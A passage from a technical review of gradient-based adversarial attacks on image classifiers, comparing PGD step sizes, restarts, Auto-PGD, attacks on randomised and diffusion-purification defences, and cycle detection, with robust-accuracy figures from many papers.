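The second attack took both larger steps and more of them. Both changes probably mattered, but their effects can't be separated from the table. The default attack stops before a pixel can cross the box, while a pixel can cross in four steps with the larger η. Mosbach and colleagues tried a grid of step sizes and step counts and found that the default combination did worse than larger steps and longer runs. They recommend searching over both settings for every model and using many restarts.

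On the logit-squeezing network, 340 of the 1,000 digits survived one 200-step run but were broken by at least one of 10,000. To see why, Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD on individual digits from 10,000 random points, using the clean-logit-pairing network, and drew a histogram of the final losses. For some digits, most runs stopped at low peaks, and only a good starting point led to a loss above 2.30, where the classifier is certain to be wrong. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, ten runs have about a 1% chance of including a successful start. The loss landscape was very different for Mądry and colleagues, whose 100,000 starts per image all ended at nearly the same loss.

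The test takes a lot of computation even for small images. At 5,000 passes a second, 10,000 runs of 200 steps take nearly seven minutes for each digit that survives. On the adversarially trained network 880 digits survived, so the test would take about four days. The 10,000 runs lowered that network's accuracy by 4.7 points more than one run did, compared with 25 and 34 points for the two defences that need little computation.

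Weak attacks can also rank defences wrongly. Under the default attack on MNIST, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy slightly, from 95.2% to 96.6%. Under the heaviest attack it seemed to lower accuracy, from 88.0% to 85.7%, although a difference of 23 digits in 1,000 is small. The reversal was clearer on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255. After ten steps of 2/255, accuracy was 27.0% with logit squeezing and 16.0% with adversarial training. After 400 steps of 4/255 the figures were 7.0% and 7.6%, and with 100 restarts they were 1.7% and 6.7%. Most of the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from the longer run with larger steps, whereas on MNIST the restarts were essential.

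Mosbach and colleagues also tested a model that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used targeted attacks with the same three settings as on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 31.8% to 10.0% and then to 3.6%. Unlike the figures for the defences that need little compute, these don't depend on whether Mosbach and colleagues reproduced the training correctly.

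SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points, could have given an early warning. On MNIST, it left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy, far below the 70.6% that default PGD left. Carlini and colleagues regard such a result as strong evidence of gradient masking, because an attacker who has the gradients should do at least as well as one who must estimate them. But SPSA also beat default PGD on the adversarially trained network, leaving 92.9% accuracy against PGD's 95.2%, so the default settings were simply weak on MNIST. SPSA also took a lot of computation, with batches of 8,192 for each of its 200 steps.

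### Randomised defences and the cost of each step

Some defences use new randomness for each classification, for example by adding noise to the image or choosing randomly among several networks. Two gradients computed at the same point then differ, and a step along either one may move the image in the wrong direction. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), computes the gradient several times and steps along the average. This multiplies the computation needed for each step by the number of gradients averaged.

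Suppose one pixel's gradient entry averages 0.1 but varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single sample has the right sign only about 58% of the time. Averaging 20 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.11, and the average has the right sign about 81% of the time. Steps based on single samples would still move the pixel in the right direction over a long run, but with many reversals.

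Carlini and colleagues suggest that, before spending all this compute, a tester fix the randomness to one value and attack the resulting ordinary classifier. If the attack still fails, something is probably wrong with the attack, and averaging won't fix it.

Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they applied AutoAttack to randomised classifiers, so each 100-step run took 2,000 gradient computations per image. One defence, combined with adversarial training, had 52.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in its developers' tests but 26.3% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein tested it on only 1,000 images because of the computation required. Other randomised defences lost between 6 and 38 percentage points at the same perturbation limit, ε = 8/255. These tests don't isolate the effect of averaging, because AutoAttack also differs from the original attacks in its step sizes and loss functions.

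Diffusion purification makes each gradient hard to compute as well as random. A diffusion model is a generative network that removes noise from images step by step. DiffPure, a well-known defence of this kind, adds random noise to an image and then uses the diffusion model to remove it, hoping to remove the adversarial perturbation too. A separate network then classifies the result. Computing an exact gradient means backpropagating through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, so early tests used approximations.

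DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports 55.96% with exact, averaged gradients, and a fall from 90.10% to 40.97% for a similar defence called GDMP. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation with a result of 46.84%. Better gradients, not just longer runs, probably account for much of these falls. The re-evaluations of DiffPure differ by up to ten points, so a tester can use exact gradients and averaging and still overestimate robustness considerably.

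*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used 200 PGD steps with averaged gradients, or 20 steps on ImageNet, and later papers have adopted this as a standard test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) and *NADD* (2026), which propose new purification defences, both average 20 gradients per step. With 200 steps on CIFAR-10, this requires 4,000 gradient computations per image, each through the whole purifier. On ImageNet, *NADD* uses 20 steps, which requires 400 computations per image.

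Both papers also save computation by testing on only 512 images. At an accuracy near 50%, a random sample of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 points either way. This is larger than the three-point error of a single 20-step run on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. A tester with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a stronger attack on fewer images and a weaker one on more. A weak attack always overstates the defence's accuracy, whereas the error from a small sample can go in either direction.

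Researchers still use short attacks on these defences too. *MANI-Pure* (2025) tests its purifier with ten PGD steps and ten samples per step, or 100 gradient computations per image, though it also reports results for AutoAttack with 100 steps.

More computation per gradient doesn't always produce a stronger attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and restore an image several times before classifying it. Attacks that computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defence used were more effective than attacks that used the same number. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, in which the gradient becomes less informative as it passes back through more rounds.

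Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that averaging gradients can mislead an attack on a defence that picks one of several classifiers at random. Suppose the defence picks between two classifiers with equal probability, and the perturbation's Euclidean length can be at most 1. The first classifier changes its answer if the image moves by 0.9 in one direction, and the second if it moves by 0.9 at right angles to that. Moving the full distance in either direction fools one classifier, so the attack succeeds half the time. The averaged gradient points midway between the two directions, and a move of length 1 along it covers only 0.71 in each, which fools neither classifier. Further steps may not help, because the averaged loss can be highest at that midway point.

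Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that PGD with averaged gradients can miss adversarial examples even when all the classifiers are linear and the average is exact. They designed an attack that takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against randomised ensembles of two networks that had seemed under PGD to be about 15% more robust than a single adversarially trained network. The ensembles were less robust than the single network under the new attack.

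## The view that the step size should adapt to the budget: Auto-PGD

Mosbach and colleagues advised testers to search over step sizes and step counts for every model. This search multiplies the computation a test needs, and the test's result depends on how thoroughly the tester searches. Croce and Hein found in 2020 that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could overestimate robustness, which they attributed to having to retune attacks for each new defence. They proposed Auto-PGD as an alternative, in which the tester chooses only the number of steps and the attack adjusts the step size η as it runs.

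### Three complaints about ordinary PGD

Croce and Hein object that ordinary PGD keeps η fixed, ignores the total number of steps available and doesn't react to its own progress.

A sign step of fixed length may never settle, even on a loss with a single peak. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel is 3 brightness levels above its original value, and η is 2 levels. A run that starts from the original value moves the pixel to 2, then 4, then back to 2, and keeps alternating. Halving η to 1 level would then take the pixel to 3.

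Ordinary PGD also takes the same first 20 steps whether the tester has allowed 20 or 1,000. If the run is already going back and forth by then, the other 980 steps add little. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss levelled off after a few steps at every fixed step size except extremely small ones, and those gave no better results in the end. They therefore call the number of steps alone a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

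Attacks with the same number of steps can differ a lot in strength. The ten-step attacks of Rajhans and Khawarey beat a single FGSM step only when η was large enough. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) describes a similar problem with a published adversarial-patch attack on robot-control policies. With the same amount of optimisation, increasing only the step size cut the robot's success rate from 18.5% to 2.5% on one task and from 70% to 47.5% on another. The published step size was a fifth of the size at which the attack stopped improving.

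The third complaint is that PGD doesn't use the loss to adjust its step size η. The loss is available at every step, but η stays the same whether the last 20 steps all raised the loss or made no progress.

### How Auto-PGD works

Auto-PGD starts with η = 2ε, so its first step moves pixels to the edges of their ranges. Croce and Hein want the early steps to explore the whole box and the later ones to search closely around the best point found.

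From the second step on, the update includes momentum, which means that part of the previous move carries over into the next one:

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three-quarters of the way to the point that step reaches, adds a quarter of the previous move, and projects the result back into the box.

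For example, if ε is 8 brightness levels, η starts at 16. The first step moves a pixel from its original value to +8. If its gradient then turns negative, plain PGD with the same η would move it to the opposite edge, at −8. Auto-PGD moves it three-quarters of that distance, 12 levels down, and adds back a quarter of the previous move, 2 levels up. The pixel ends at −2, inside the box, whereas plain PGD with steps of 2ε can only land on the edges.

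These early steps resemble the Frank–Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards a corner of the box and so never needs a projection. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared several versions of this method with PGD on three types of model and two datasets. The plain version lowered accuracy more than PGD in every case, and the paper suggests that an adaptive step size could improve the attack further.

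Throughout the run, Auto-PGD records the highest loss so far and the point where it occurred. At each checkpoint it halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The previous checkpoint left η unchanged, and the run has found no higher loss since then.

The second condition catches runs that cycle without making progress. Suppose the loss repeatedly climbs from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and then drops back to 1.0. Three in four steps raise the loss, which is enough to pass the first test, but the loss never exceeds 1.3.

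Whenever Auto-PGD halves η, it also goes back to the best point so far, because smaller steps explore a smaller region and should start somewhere promising. Croce and Hein call this a restart, although it doesn't begin from a new random point. The attack returns the best point it found, which may not be the last. Each step takes as much computation as a step of ordinary PGD.

### The schedule for 100 steps

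The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval is then shorter than the one before by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 steps the checkpoints fall as follows:

| Checkpoint | Steps since the previous one | Improving steps needed to keep η | η up to this checkpoint if all earlier ones halved it | The same in brightness levels, for ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
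| 22 | 22 | 17 | 2ε | 16 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε | 8 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/2 | 4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/4 | 2 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/8 | 1 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/16 | 0.5 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/32 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 | 0.125 |

At step 22, for instance, the attack halves η if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss from the previous step. It also halves η if none of the steps reached a higher loss than the starting point, even if 17 or more were improvements.

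Eight halvings would leave η at ε/128, but in Croce and Hein's pseudocode no step follows the last checkpoint, so the smallest step a run can take is ε/64. For ε = 8/255, this is an eighth of a brightness level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The test feeds the network unrounded pixel values, so steps this small still change its input.

If every checkpoint halves η, the steps after the 80th can move a pixel by only about 0.7ε in total, ignoring momentum, while the box is 2ε wide. By then the run has more or less settled on one part of the box. If a run keeps making progress, its steps stay larger for longer.

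The checkpoints scale with the budget, beginning at step 6 in a 25-step run and at step 220 in a 1,000-step run. The longer run is still taking steps of 2ε at step 100, so a tester can't use its first 100 steps to find out what a 100-step run would have achieved. The doubling test of Carlini and colleagues therefore needs a fresh run for each number of steps.

A shorter run also compresses the whole schedule instead of cutting off its end, so shortening the run probably weakens the attack less. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack's gradient runs from 100 steps to 40 to save computation, and robust accuracy was about 0.5% higher than on RobustBench. The shorter runs may not explain the whole difference, because the paper also dropped one of the four attacks and used only a quarter of the test images.

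Croce and Hein used the same constants for every model, such as the 75% threshold and the first checkpoint at 22%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes Auto-PGD with η starting at 2ε and halving at preset checkpoints.

### Auto-PGD against fixed step sizes

Croce and Hein first compared the methods on the two networks that Mądry and colleagues released and on two trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and Auto-PGD with six budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps. They recorded the best loss and the robust accuracy as each run progressed, using 1,000 test images per network.

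Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the run spent longer exploring. PGD with a fixed step size levelled off at a lower loss, whatever the step size. On MNIST, PGD reached a much lower loss without momentum than with it, so some of Auto-PGD's advantage over ordinary PGD comes from momentum rather than the schedule.

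A broader comparison covered 43 networks from published defences, with 100 steps and five restarts for each attack. Croce and Hein ran PGD with η at ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, and compared Auto-PGD with whichever of the six did best on each network. This is a demanding baseline, since a tester would have to run all six attacks to obtain it. With the cross-entropy loss, they count Auto-PGD as winning on 32 of the 43 networks, although two of these are ties to two decimal places.

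Auto-PGD's average gain over a fixed step size was small. It left an average accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for PGD with momentum and η = ε/4, the fixed setting that most often did best. PGD with momentum and η = 2ε was slightly stronger on average than the ε/4 setting, at about 54.7%. With two other losses, Auto-PGD's advantage over the ε/4 setting was 1.0 points (the Carlini–Wagner loss) and 1.9 points (a loss that Croce and Hein designed).

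The usual gain with cross-entropy was even smaller than 0.84 points. The median over the 43 networks was 0.25 points, and one network contributed about a quarter of the total gain. That network came from Mustafa and colleagues, who in 2019 proposed a defence that separates the classes in a network's internal layers. The table shows it next to the two networks released by Mądry and colleagues and one that Wang and Zhang trained in 2019 with a variant of adversarial training. The last column gives accuracy under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

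| Network | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | PGD with momentum, ε/4 | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.56% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 90.29% | 89.40% | 88.50% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 13.33% | 4.48% | 0.28% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 69.06% | 67.77% | 26.93% |

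A step size of 2ε is the worst fixed choice on the first two networks and the best on the other two. A tester who always used ε/4, which Durgule described in 2026 as consistent with common practice, would have done well on the first network but overestimated the robustness of the third by more than 13 points. Auto-PGD is useful mainly because it avoids such mistakes without a search over step sizes. A tester who has already found a good fixed step size usually gains little by switching to it.

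Auto-PGD did worse than the best fixed setting on 11 networks. The gap was less than 0.1 points on five and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six. On all six, the best setting was plain PGD with η = 2ε and no momentum. Croce and Hein suspect that these six defences cause gradient masking, reshaping the loss so that its gradients are a poor guide. Very large steps then work as a kind of random search that the gradient only loosely directs, and Auto-PGD loses this advantage when it shortens its steps.

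But the winning attack wasn't reliable on those six networks either. It left them with 17 to 34 points more accuracy than AutoAttack did. When an attack follows cross-entropy gradients that carry little information, a better step size recovers only a small part of the error.

### Schedules fixed in advance and random step sizes

A simpler way to shorten the steps is to decide the whole schedule before the run. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images, trying to make them give a chosen response. With a fixed step size, the loss fell steadily at first, but after 100 to 200 steps the attack began to alternate between success and failure, so they multiplied the step size η by a constant factor after every step. With a factor of 0.99, for example, η would fall to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps.

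*PGD-Imp* (2024) also sets its step sizes in advance, scaling them to add up to exactly ε. It uses up to 100 steps, though the reported runs averaged 34, and it fooled the attacked models on 99.9% of images. The method is designed to keep perturbations hard to see, and its schedule suits that purpose better than a worst-case test, because a pixel that moves once in the wrong direction can no longer reach the correct edge of the allowed range.

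*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) makes the step size random instead of shrinking it. At every step, it draws a separate step size for each pixel, uniformly between zero and twice a chosen average. In the earlier example, where a fixed η of 2 sent a pixel back and forth between 2 and 4, random steps would sometimes land it close to 3. The steps don't shrink over time, so the run never settles, but it stops as soon as it fools the classifier.

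Chiang and colleagues tested the method on the two networks of Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, 20 random-sized steps reduced accuracy to 45.92%, compared with 47.04% for 20 fixed-size steps and 45.21% for ten runs of 20 fixed-size steps. Random step sizes therefore gave about 60% of the improvement from ten runs, with the compute of one. They also found that tuning the fixed step size made ordinary PGD stronger, so part of the advantage came from a poor default step size.

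With 100 steps, the advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to 0.09 points, or nine images in 10,000. Chiang and colleagues nevertheless say, based on plots that average eight trials, that the margin widens with more steps. On MNIST, the advantage of random step sizes over fixed ones lasted, at 0.84 points with 100 steps and 0.91 with 500.

Croce and Hein attacked the same networks, which allows a rough comparison at 100 steps per run:

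| Attack | Runs | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed η | 1 | 45.29% | 92.52% |
| WITCHcraft, random η | 1 | 45.20% | 91.68% |
| Auto-PGD | 1 | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD | 5 | 44.56% | 89.40% |

One run of Auto-PGD did better on MNIST than WITCHcraft with 500 steps, which left 91.00% accuracy. Five runs also did slightly better than the 50 runs of ordinary PGD in the MNIST challenge, which left 89.62% after ten times as many steps. On this network, combining momentum with shrinking steps saved a lot of computation. The differences on CIFAR-10 are much smaller in absolute terms, but one 100-step run of Auto-PGD also beat ten 20-step runs of PGD while using half as many steps in total.

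### Updates without the sign function

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attack could use the size of each gradient entry as well as its sign. Simply removing the sign function made the attack weaker. After seven steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 44.54% without the sign and 43.19% with it. Without the sign, 59% of pixels had reached the edge of their range, compared with 87% under ordinary PGD.

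Yang and colleagues blame clipping for part of this. If a large gradient pushes a pixel far past its limit, clipping moves it back to the limit, and the attack loses the information about how strong the push was. They therefore keep a second, hidden perturbation that is not clipped. The attack adds each gradient, multiplied by η, to the hidden values, and clips a copy of them whenever it needs an image for the network.

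Suppose the limit is 8 brightness levels and a pixel's hidden value has reached 20, so the network receives 8. If the next gradient contributes −5, the hidden value falls to 15 and the network still receives 8. Without the hidden value, the same gradient would have reduced the 8 to 3. One opposing gradient therefore can't undo a strong earlier trend, so the method retains past gradients somewhat as momentum does.

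The new method left 42.88% accuracy on the same network, 0.31 points less than PGD. Yang and colleagues then ran seven-step attacks in 19 settings with networks from RobustBench, tuning the step size for each method. Their method matched PGD in two settings and beat it in the other 17, by at most 1.15 points. Its advantage tended to be larger with larger ε, and it narrowed as they raised the number of steps from 5 to 20.

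They also replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with raw-gradient steps, which lowered accuracy on 11 robust networks by between 0 and 0.33 points. A good start therefore still helps slightly after 98 more steps, but the tester has to tune the step size for the first two by hand, which Auto-PGD was meant to make unnecessary.

The method seemed much more useful in adversarial training, where it raised robust accuracy by 1.7 to 16.8 points over training on PGD examples. But Yang and colleagues measured this with a ten-step PGD attack, which is too short to show whether the networks would withstand a longer one.

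### Adaptive matrices

Another group of methods gives each pixel its own step size based on past gradients. Taking the sign of a gradient entry is the same as dividing it by its absolute value. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) instead divide it by the root mean square of all that pixel's gradient entries so far, as in AdaGrad, a standard optimisation method. These divisors form a diagonal matrix, which is the "adaptive matrix" in the title. The overall step size also shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number.

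If a pixel's gradient is 1, 1 and then 0.1 over three steps, for example, the third sign step is as long as each of the first two. The root mean square of the three values is about 0.82, so AdaGrad takes only 12% of a full step, before the overall reduction. AdaGrad therefore moves a pixel less as its gradient shrinks, while PGD keeps moving it by η. The paper's main method, AdaMI, applies the same idea to momentum, dividing by a running average of past momentum values.

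Tao and colleagues prove that the average of the points AdaMI visits approaches the highest loss in the box if the loss is concave there, which rules out separate maxima. They justify this assumption by the small size of the box. But Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima in boxes of similar size, so the proof doesn't show that an attack on a network with such maxima finds the worst case.

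### Fooling the attacked network and fooling others

Papers on step schedules often measure transfer, which is how well adversarial examples created on one network work against another, whose gradients may not be available to the attacker. A test of robust accuracy depends on how well the attack does against the network it works on directly. An improvement in one doesn't imply an improvement in the other.

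The two come apart clearly in the results for undefended ImageNet classifiers. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, modified a momentum attack so that the factor applied to each pixel's momentum can shrink during a run but never grow. The next table shows how often this and the other methods succeeded after ten steps, against the network under attack and against a second one:

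| Change to the attack | Attacked network | Success there | Second network | Success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD → Auto-PGD | ResNet-34 | 98.7% → 99.6% | DenseNet-121 | 20.6% → 22.2% |
| Momentum attack → AdaMI | ResNet-34 | 100% → 100% | DenseNet-121 | 47.2% → 51.5% |
| PGD → raw gradient with hidden values | ResNet-50 | 99.97% → 99.30% | DenseNet-121 | 54.5% → 59.4% |
| Momentum attack → shrinking factors | ResNet-50 | 100% → 100% | VGG-16 | 59.4% → 67.2% |

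The first three rows use ε = 8/255 and the last uses 16/255. The older methods already succeeded almost every time on the attacked networks, so these experiments can't show whether the new schedules would make a robustness test more accurate. Most of the improvement is in transfer to other networks, where Auto-PGD hardly helps and momentum matters far more than any of the schedules.

The gains are smaller when the second network is robust. At ε = 8/255 on ImageNet, the raw-gradient method raised transfer success on three robust networks by less than one point each. Shrinking factors raised success from 40.7% to 41.1% on an adversarially trained network. They didn't always help on undefended networks. When Tao, Dai and colleagues added them to a stronger transfer attack, success against one vision transformer fell from 65.3% to 58.7%. Their method also uses a base step two to four times the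 standard one, which may explain some of its gains.

More steps can even make transfer worse. In the same 2026 paper, a sign attack on ResNet-50 fooled a second network, Inception-v3, on 37.1% of images after a two-step run but only 15.5% after a 20-step run. Tao and colleagues suggest that the attack overshoots because its steps don't shrink during the run. That is hard to reconcile with their set-up, which sets η to ε divided by the number of steps, so the 20-step attack takes steps a tenth as long as the two-step attack. The longer attack may instead fit ResNet-50's peculiarities too closely, which would hurt transfer without weakening the attack on ResNet-50.

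## What it means when an attack stops improving

Much of the advice so far depends on how a tester interprets a plateau. Mądry and colleagues took it as a sign that short runs were enough, Carlini and colleagues use it to choose the number of steps, and Auto-PGD halves the step size η when it detects one. But an attack can stop improving for three different reasons, and the tester sees the same flat curve in each case. There may be no adversarial example within the limit. There may be one that the run can't reach because it is stuck elsewhere. Or raising the loss may not bring the run any closer to a wrong answer.

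### How a run gets into a cycle

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues studied one way of getting stuck that a tester can detect during the run. If ordinary PGD returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the steps it took from there and loops forever.

This is true only if η is fixed, the attack has no momentum and the classifier is deterministic. Otherwise the attack could move to a new point after the second visit.

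An attack can return to exactly the same image, even one with thousands of pixel values, because sign steps of a fixed length allow each pixel only a few values. If ε is 8 brightness levels and η is 2, a pixel that starts from its original value can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 levels above or below it. Many pixels also reach a limit and stay there, because the gradient keeps pushing them outwards.

Doldo and colleagues illustrate the result with two pixels. Suppose each can change by up to 8 levels, and the nearest adversarial example raises the first pixel by 12 levels and the second by 1, which puts it outside the box. The gradient points towards this example. From (8, 0), the attack raises both pixels by 2, reaching (10, 2), and projection returns it to (8, 2). The second pixel is now above 1, so the next step raises the first pixel and lowers the second, reaching (10, 0). Projection returns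 the attack to (8, 0), where it was two steps earlier. The attack alternates between these two points however many steps the tester allows.

The same thing happens with real images. Doldo and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that Carmon and colleagues had trained in 2019, partly on unlabelled images. In one two-point cycle, the cosine similarity between successive sign patterns settled at about 0.7, which means about 15% of the signs flipped at each step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, counting each colour separately, so roughly 460 of them must have moved back and forth while the other 2,600 stayed at their limits. Some cycles were longer, and cycles of four or more points were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) than on ImageNet.

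They found no cycles in the interior of the box, but a point counts as being on the edge as soon as one pixel is at its limit, and the other pixels may still be stepping over a point with higher loss. In the two-pixel example, the run never visits (8, 1), which is closer to the adversarial example than either point in the cycle. If the classifier were wrong at (8, 1) but right at (8, 0) and (8, 2), the run would miss an adversarial example inside the box. A cycle therefore proves that this run will find nothing more, but not that the image is robust.

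### Stopping at the first repeat

To detect a cycle, the attack has to check whether each perturbation has occurred before. Storing every perturbation would take a lot of memory, so Doldo and colleagues store a hash of each one, a short number computed from all its pixel values. Identical perturbations have identical hashes, and the attack stops when a hash appears for the second time. To save time, they compute most of the hash on the graphics processor by multiplying the perturbation by a fixed random vector.

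Different perturbations could share a hash, which would end a run too early and overstate robustness. This doesn't seem to have mattered in practice, since robust accuracy was the same to two decimal places with and without detection on all 12 models tested.

Stopping at a genuine repeat can't change the result if the attack checks the classifier's answer after every step, because by then it has tested every point in the cycle. But Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of a run even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. If a run alternates between a point that fools the classifier and one that doesn't, such code reports success or failure depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

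### Twelve robust models

The 12 models came from RobustBench. Doldo and colleagues attacked each with a single run of up to 1,000 steps from the original image, using a step size of η = ε/4. The perturbation limit ε was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets. Both versions of the attack stopped as soon as they fooled the classifier, so the savings come almost entirely from images on which the attack failed.

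Cycle detection saved between 90% and 92% of the steps on four of the five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth. The CIFAR results varied more. In the next table, the third column gives the average number of steps on images that the attack failed to fool, and the last column gives RobustBench's figures for AutoAttack:

| Network | Steps saved | Steps per surviving image | Accuracy, plain PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
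|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (85.21% clean) | 1.7% | 983 | 44.93% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (80.18% clean) | 1.7% | 983 | 40.22% | 35.15% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 96.2% | 37 | 48.19% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 95.6% | 41 | 38.93% | 35.08% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 45.8% | 542 | 62.01% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 95.4% | 44 | 59.05% | 57.58% |
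| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 96.4% | 35 | 59.61% | 56.66% |

XCiT-L12 is a type of vision transformer, and the others are convolutional networks or combinations of them. On most models, running time fell by nearly as much as the number of steps. On the two adaptive-smoothing networks, the hashing made the test up to 2% slower. Detection saves less on shorter attacks, but with a limit of 100 steps it still removed 20% to 60% of the steps on several models.

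These results support short runs on the models where runs cycle early, at least for this form of PGD. If a typical run on the WideResNet-70-16 starts repeating within about 40 steps, allowing it 1,000 steps adds almost nothing. Such a run also passes the doubling test of Carlini and colleagues, because the extra steps only revisit old points.

But many of the images on which these runs got stuck were not robust. On the same network, 4,819 of the 10,000 test images survived plain PGD, after an average of 36.6 steps. With an average that low, at most 176 of them can have used all 1,000 steps without cycling. Only 4,267 images survived AutoAttack, so it must have fooled at least 552 of the 4,819. Even if those 552 included all 176, PGD ended in a cycle on at least 376 images that had an adversarial example within the limit.

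Plain PGD came within 3 points of AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it came within 1 point for all but one model. Doldo and colleagues suggest that PGD with a fixed step size may give tighter estimates on larger images. The perturbation limit could also explain the pattern, since ε was half as large on ImageNet and a network's loss is usually closer to linear over a smaller range of perturbations.

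### The two networks that did not cycle

Both exceptions come from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023). The method combines a standard network, which is accurate on clean images but easy to attack, with an adversarially robust one. A third network, the mixing network, sets how much weight each gets for a given input.

Doldo and colleagues report the lack of savings but don't explain it. The architecture of the robust half is probably not the reason, because RobustBench lists it as a WideResNet-70-16, the same as the network that cycled after 37 steps on average. In one of the two exceptions, the robust half was also trained on as many extra synthetic images as that network, 50 million. The standard network and the mixing network are therefore more likely causes.

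A cycle requires the signs of all 3,072 gradient entries to repeat exactly, except at pixels where a sign change doesn't affect the move. The gradient of a standard network tends to change sharply over short distances, and the mixing weight also changes as the image moves. Either could keep flipping a few signs, which is enough to prevent an exact return. Rounding differences between two computations of the same gradient could do the same. A tester could check for rounding by running the attack twice from the same point and comparing the paths. The tester could then hold the mixing weight constant to see whether cycles appear.

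These runs kept moving but gained very little from extra steps. The runs that Doldo and colleagues limited to 500 steps left the two networks with 45.02% and 40.30% accuracy. With a limit of 1,000 steps, accuracy was 44.93% and 40.22%, a drop of only nine and eight images in 10,000. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another 6.2 and 5.1 points. An attack can therefore plateau without cycling, and such a plateau is no better evidence of robustness than one caused by cycling.

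### A loss that hides the weak half of a model

The ImageNet exception is apparently MixedNUTS, which kept 67.52% accuracy under plain PGD. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported 58.50% in *MixedNUTS*, using a version of AutoAttack adapted to their model. Under plain PGD, the model looked 8 points more robust than any of the other four ImageNet models, but the adapted attack removes that lead. Cycle detection saved 92% of the steps on this model.

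MixedNUTS also combines a standard network with a robust one, but with fixed weights. It converts the standard network's output to probability 1 for its top class and 0 for every other class. A small change to the image usually doesn't change these probabilities, so their gradient is zero. PGD therefore follows only the robust network's gradient, even though the standard network also affects the final answer.

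Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.75 and gives the true class a probability of 0.55 and a wrong class 0.40. The standard network adds its weight of 0.25 to whichever class it prefers:

| Standard network's vote | Combined score, true class | Combined score, wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| True class | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Wrong class | 0.41 | 0.55 |

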